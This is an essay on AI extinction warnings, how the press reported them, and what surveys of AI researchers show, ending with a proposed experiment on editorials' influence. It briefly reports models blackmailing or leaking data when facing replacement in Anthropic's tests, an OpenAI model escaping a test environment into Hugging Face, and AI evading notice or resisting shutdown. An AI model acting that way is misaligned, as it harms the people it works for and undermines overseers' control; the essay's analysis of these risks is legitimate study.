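This is correct only if the steps are independent. If one unknown fact, such as how capable AI will become, decides all four, they succeed or fail together and the answer is 50%. A forecaster who gives only the final number doesn't show which assumption produced it. Davila Montenegro wanted forecasters to state their assumptions and the observations that would change their estimate.

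He applied the same caution to experiments. In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests of 16 models in simulated companies, where some models resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. The researchers had deliberately restricted the models' harmless options. Such a test can expose dangerous behaviour, but estimating how often it would occur in real use requires knowing how often similar situations arise and how well safeguards work.

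Trends in test scores have a similar limit. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. A result of eight hours means that the agent succeeds on half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours, not that it can work reliably for eight hours on any task. Improvement on this measure is relevant to a forecast, but using it to predict the date of a catastrophe requires an explanation of how the improvement would cause one.

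He also did not think physical limits settle the matter. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030. AI's growth depends on building that capacity, but a harmful system could use existing computers.

His advice to editors was practical:

- Say near the top whether the evidence is a laboratory result, an expert's forecast or a hypothetical scenario.
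- Keep words such as "could" in the headline, and link to the original.
- Ask what connects the ability that researchers have observed to the harm they fear.
- Explain whether a probability comes from a model or is someone's personal judgement.
- Disclose the speaker's interests without treating them as proof of insincerity.

He also warned against reassurance without evidence. Like Huw Price, he thought that a credible path to severe harm could justify precautions before anyone had a precise probability.

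### How the warnings and the coverage measure up

Hubinger's post meets this standard better than many of its critics acknowledged. He named an event, the death of all humans, and a period of ten years, and he made clear that the number was his own opinion. But he did not explain in the post how he reached the number or what would change it. Marks was vaguer, because "similarly bad outcomes" could include many things. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" does not define an event, so nobody could compare it with Hubinger's or average the two.

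Hinton has put the probability at 10% to 20%. He also told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Reporters who omit this remark make the range look like a measurement.

Coxon's best-known sentence is mostly a claim about his colleagues, and he was well placed to make it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) thought Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies believed, but saw less reason to trust their knowledge of how the world works outside their technical field. Marcus had never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would manage to kill every last person. This is a serious gap in the argument for literal extinction, but it matters less for a permanent loss of control,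 which would not require killing everyone.

The full title of Marcus's article ends with "by 2030", so it is also a dated forecast, but in the opposite direction. He gave reasons to think extinction by then very unlikely, but the title's "is not going to" is as unconditional as the headlines Davila Montenegro feared.

News reports mostly kept the word "could", but some changed other parts of the warnings. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 summarised the posts as seven AI researchers warning that AI might wipe out humanity within this decade. Hubinger's ten-year estimate runs to 2036, so the summary shortened it by about six years. PBS understated the danger, reporting that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade. That phrase can describe a risk to a few people, whereas Coxon had said that AI could kill everyone.

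*A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, used the term "thought experiment" to introduce the scenario of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. This label meets one of Davila Montenegro's demands, since readers could otherwise mistake the scenario for a prediction.

### Did the AI industry impose the story?

Philip Ball, a British science writer and former editor at *Nature*, blamed the industry more than the headlines. Both of his articles on the subject gave his own views, not the journal's. In the first, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), a column of 14 September, he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complained that journalists had not asked how Hubinger arrived at his number, which seemed "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities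 work".

They should have asked. But people regularly give probabilities for events with no track record, such as the outcome of a new kind of surgery, and these can be useful if the person has good reasons for them. Davila Montenegro allowed for such expert judgement, provided reporters label it.

Ball made his larger argument in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published online on 7 October and in the November issue of Prospect, a British magazine. Its subheading calls AI's destruction of humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball thought companies had taken advantage of a public that grew up with stories about intelligent machines, and of politicians and journalists who had little practice in questioning technologists. In his view, this helped them cultivate a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, which they came to believe themselves.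 Because they also present technical progress as inevitable, the public is left to fear the technology and defer to the people who make it. Ball concluded that the real counter-argument was about this framing, "not about the numbers or probabilities".

Ball was right that interviewers did not press the insiders hard. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and by Ball's account the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." A forecast of extinction depends on how a pandemic spreads and how an army would respond to an attack, and someone who can train a language model does not necessarily know either.

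The word "imposed" is harder to defend, and Ball's own examples count against it. He mentioned the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose warnings had helped earn him ITIF's mock prize in January 2016, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. He also mentioned Yudkowsky and Soares, who run a research institute and want nobody to build such a system.

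Academics with no evident stake in the leading AI companies have continued to issue warnings. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026), in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, defended an earlier paper about AI that could evolve, with the versions best at spreading becoming more common. Two of the three work at Hungarian institutions, one in a department of ecology and theoretical biology. Boudry agreed that such uncontrolled evolution would be a high-level threat, but thought they had overstated how close it was. The dispute was about biology and timing, and neither side relied on the word of a chief executive. Imagining the Digital Future (2026) published an essay by a member of Mila, the AI institute in Montréal, who complained that a survey about resilience seemed "premised on the continued existence of humans".

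Some of the people who warned had also given something up. According to 虎嗅网, Coxon left Anthropic about two months before his shares were due to vest, and said he therefore no longer had a reason to talk up the company's value. People in the industry also disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one. Perry Metzger, who chairs a group that wants limits on AI regulation, said people who list such threats are "nuts".

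Counting outsiders does not fully answer Ball, because the line between them and the industry is blurred. Paul Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, later led alignment work at OpenAI, and left. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, and announced in the same week that he was returning to OpenAI to work on safety. His career suggests that influence has also run the other way, with people who already feared advanced AI going on to shape the companies. A more modest version of Ball's argument is that the companies amplified an existing story and made themselves its main interpreters. That is plausible but, like the 2023 argument from company interests, it leaves open whether the story is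 true.

Ball was more persuasive about responsibility. Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Many reports said the model had "gone rogue". In his September column Ball cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Calling the model a rogue makes the company's negligence easy to overlook. Coxon, however, accused both his former employers by name of acting irresponsibly, and a company would be unlikely to want to impose that story shortly before selling shares to the public.

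Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, in Scientific American, reported that security experts, judging by the incidents already on record, wanted tighter oversight but saw no need for panic. Ball argued that the OpenAI model was never out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the incident was close to a takeover. But an off switch only helps if someone is watching, and people who fear loss of control expect future systems to be much better at avoiding notice.

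## What researchers believe, and whether editorials changed it

The insiders who spoke out in September 2026 were a few people at a few companies. Surveys of far more researchers show that, years before the public warnings, many gave AI some chance of causing a catastrophe. The surveys don't show whether *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial changed anyone's mind.

An editorial might also change what people are willing to say without changing what they believe, so belief and legitimacy should be measured separately. Here, a concern is legitimate to the extent that researchers state it openly, journals print it, funders pay for work on it and critics argue with it. Anyone can check for these four signs, but a concern that shows all of them can still be mistaken.

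Worry about extinction had some legitimacy before the editorial appeared, since hundreds of people had signed the extinction statement a month earlier. *Science* published the paper by Bengio and colleagues the following year. Funding for surveys of AI researchers had also been easy to find, according to *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a defence of the surveys that Grace leads at the research group AI Impacts.

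Scholarly criticism developed more slowly, and Swoboda and colleagues still found little of it in January 2025. By November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) described the question as having moved "from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate".

### The survey of 2023

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported a survey from autumn 2023, a few months after the editorial. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) answered. Each person received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two of the questions had also been in the 2022 survey.

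| Cause named in the question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

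Respondents asked about extinction caused by losing control of AI gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about extinction caused by AI advances in general. The first can't be more probable than the second, because losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, but with samples this large, chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

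Grace and colleagues acknowledged that wording can greatly affect answers, citing a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on whether they had first seen example odds of rare events. The 5% figure is therefore rough, but it shows that the typical respondent did not think the idea absurd.

A common objection is that worried people were more likely to take part. In her *FAQ*, Grace replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but if people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer probably depends little on expertise.

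Some researchers disliked the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace answered that there should be at least one survey of whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern.

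However, 55% of the respondents also said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

### Where the 3% comes from

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower number. In June and July 2024, the team, at University College London, surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% and malicious use, the largest category, for 10.6%. Misuse, misinformation and job losses also came well ahead of existential risk.

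Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presented this as a correction to media hype, with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". But respondents gave only their greatest worry. If every researcher thought extinction had a 5% chance and was nearly certain that AI would spread misinformation, they might all name misinformation and none would name extinction.

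The 2023 survey shows the same pattern. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but most did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Both surveys suggest that most researchers take the risk somewhat seriously but don't consider it the top priority.

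The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the team grouped the answers. Separate categories covered "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). If no answer was counted twice, these three and existential risk add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Some of those answers had nothing to do with extinction, so 10.4% is a generous upper figure. Malicious use could likewise be combined with misuse, for a total of about 20%.

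Grace considered her own survey more reliable, partly because 15% of the people she contacted had answered, against 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues reported a response rate of 7.6% for the London survey, but they seem to have counted everyone who started the questionnaire, whereas Grace's 4% matches the number of responses they analysed. Either rate is low enough that the results could be heavily biased. O'Donovan and colleagues objected in turn that asking AI researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much they disagree.

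*Nature*'s editors could cite the 3% in support of their priorities, but not in support of their contrast between existential risks and "actual risks".

### Disagreement among experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academic researchers, to find the beliefs behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group thought of AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself.

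Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents held both views. Evidently, people can consider a concern legitimate for researchers even if they think it is exaggerated.

Field also found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and safety researchers, who knew the term best, were a group of about ten. Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The reverse could also be true, because someone who finds the danger implausible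 has little reason to read about it.

A later study of a broader set of disasters produced more alarming numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no additional measures. Assuming sensible, affordable precautions, they put five risks above 10%.

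"Catastrophe" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The estimated chance of catastrophe from false information, which *Nature*'s editors would call a present harm, was 12.8%. Treating the 18 risks as independent would not give a valid combined forecast. Eighteen independent chances of 10% would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely, but the same event could belong to several categories, and Saeri and colleagues warned that the outcomes are probably correlated. They also noted that experts who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study, so money for work on catastrophic AI risk no longer comes only from donors who already fear extinction.

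The newest forecasts are from May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10% if by then it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how fast AI will improve.

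### How an editorial could influence researchers

One way an editorial could change researchers' beliefs is by signalling which views are respectable. Price criticised *Nature*'s editorial partly because he thought the journal had "a bigger pulpit in science policy" than any individual scientist. A young researcher who read it might have concluded that talking about extinction would look foolish. Cowen and some LessWrong users did take the editorial as a sign of what respectable scientists thought, but none of them is known to have changed their own views.

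The best evidence on how readers react to a *Nature* editorial comes from *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023), an experiment on the journal's endorsement of Joe Biden. The endorsement lowered trust in the journal among Donald Trump's supporters and persuaded hardly anyone. It also reduced the share of Trump's supporters who asked for the journal's article on vaccines from 37% to 23%. If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the 2023 editorial persuaded few of them and somewhat lowered trust in *Nature* among those who feared extinction.

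AI researchers may well have reacted differently from voters, who had firm opinions about Trump. Many of the researchers had barely thought about extinction and may have been easier to influence. The editorial also took a position on policy rather than backing a candidate. Zhang cites an earlier experiment in which scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility.

An editorial can also give one side something to cite, and there is clear evidence that the June 2023 editorial did. Hoes and Gilardi cited it for the view that present harms are more urgent than speculative ones. Swoboda and colleagues listed it first among their sources for the distraction hypothesis, and Price made it his main target. But all of them cited it to test or dispute its claims. By arguing so prominently against talk of extinction, the editors gave people a reason to publish more about it in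 academic journals, the opposite of what they had asked for.

The effect was probably modest, because these authors could have found the same view elsewhere. Hoes and Gilardi also cited an essay in *Scientific American* and Crawford and Calo's 2016 Comment in *Nature*.

The editorial may also have affected what authors submitted. People working on extinction might have decided that *Nature* would reject their papers, and critics of the idea might have felt encouraged to write. There is hardly any evidence on this, because nobody records the papers that authors decide not to submit. Swoboda and colleagues could name few scholarly critics a year and a half later, so the editorial evidently did not prompt a large number of rigorous papers supporting its view. Other changes affect submissions too. According to the University of Washington, the paper by Jecker and colleagues cites a 2023 analysis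 that found AI ethics research moving from academic authors towards authors linked to the technology industry.

### Why the surveys cannot show an effect

Only the surveys of 2022 and 2023 asked AI researchers the same extinction questions before and after June 2023. As the table shows, neither median changed, and the means moved by about one percentage point or less. The surveys can't rule out an effect from the editorial, because so few people answered these questions in 2022 that the true average could have risen or fallen by three or four points undetected. Grace and colleagues also expanded their pool between the surveys, from two conferences to six conferences and journals.

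Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton left Google, and thousands of people signed the open letters. The year in which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. If the warnings and the progress in AI made people more worried while the editorial made them less worried, the effects could have cancelled out.

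In the same surveys, respondents also divided 100% among possible long-run effects of AI that surpasses people, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average share given to the worst outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Crediting *Nature*'s editors with that fall would be selective, because answers to the questions about extinction itself barely changed.

Later surveys do not show whether opinion changed, because they asked different people about different things. The 5% figure from 2023 is for extinction or permanent disempowerment, while the 10% figure from 2026 is for the death of a tenth of humanity in a future of rapid progress. Grace repeated her survey in 2024, but the results, which had not been released by October 2025, will show only whether opinion changed and not why.

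A more basic difficulty is that confidential surveys can't measure people's willingness to voice concern in public, which may have been the main thing that changed in 2023. The median researcher had already given an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance in 2016, in Grace's first survey. An editorial that made researchers keep quiet could therefore have reduced the concern's legitimacy without changing the figures in the table.

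### An experiment that could

Field's survey included a small experiment that comes close to testing whether editorials change readers' views. He randomly gave each participant one of four texts, including an argument by Russell, a dramatic scenario of rapid progress, and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. He found no significant effect, but only 87 people completed the experiment, about 22 per text, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

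In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of existential risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band after the talk. This shift is hard to interpret because there was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, so results from the general public may not apply to researchers.

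A better study would randomly assign AI researchers to four groups:

- The first group would read *Nature*'s editorial of June 2023.
- The second would read the same text without the journal's name.
- The third would read the journal's 2016 editorial, in which the editors said that the extreme scenario "cannot be discounted".
- The fourth would read a *Nature* editorial on an unrelated subject.

Comparing the first two groups would separate the influence of *Nature*'s name from that of the arguments, and the fourth group would show what researchers think when they have read neither editorial on AI. The third group's results would be harder to interpret, because the two editorials differ in more than their view of the risk. But both editorials are real, so nobody would have to deceive the participants.

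All of them would then estimate the probability of extinction, using Grace's wording. They would also say whether they would sign a public statement about it, advise a student to work on it, or submit a paper on it to a leading journal, and how they think their colleagues would react. These questions matter more than the estimate because an editorial can affect someone's reputation more directly than it can affect the evidence. Zhang's example suggests adding a real choice, such as an invitation to sign a letter.

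The sample would have to be large. In the 2023 survey, the answers to the first extinction question had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they were spread, of 23 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² ÷ 3² ≈ 920 people.

Four groups would need about 3,700 participants in total. At Grace's response rate of 15%, the organisers would have to invite almost 25,000 researchers, more than she could reach in 2023. At $50 each, a payment she mentions, payments to participants alone would total about $185,000. Asking everyone for an estimate beforehand would reduce the number needed, though some people would repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

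Even this study would miss part of an editorial's effect, because researchers who read it alone would learn what the editors think, but normally they would also know that their supervisors, reviewers and colleagues had probably seen it. The organisers could capture more of this effect by choosing whole laboratories at random and sending the editorial to everyone in them. To measure the effect on submissions, journals would have to open their records. A researcher could then check whether manuscripts on extinction declined more at *Nature* after June 2023 than at journals whose editors had taken no position. This comparison would account for events that affected all journals at once, such as the release of ChatGPT.
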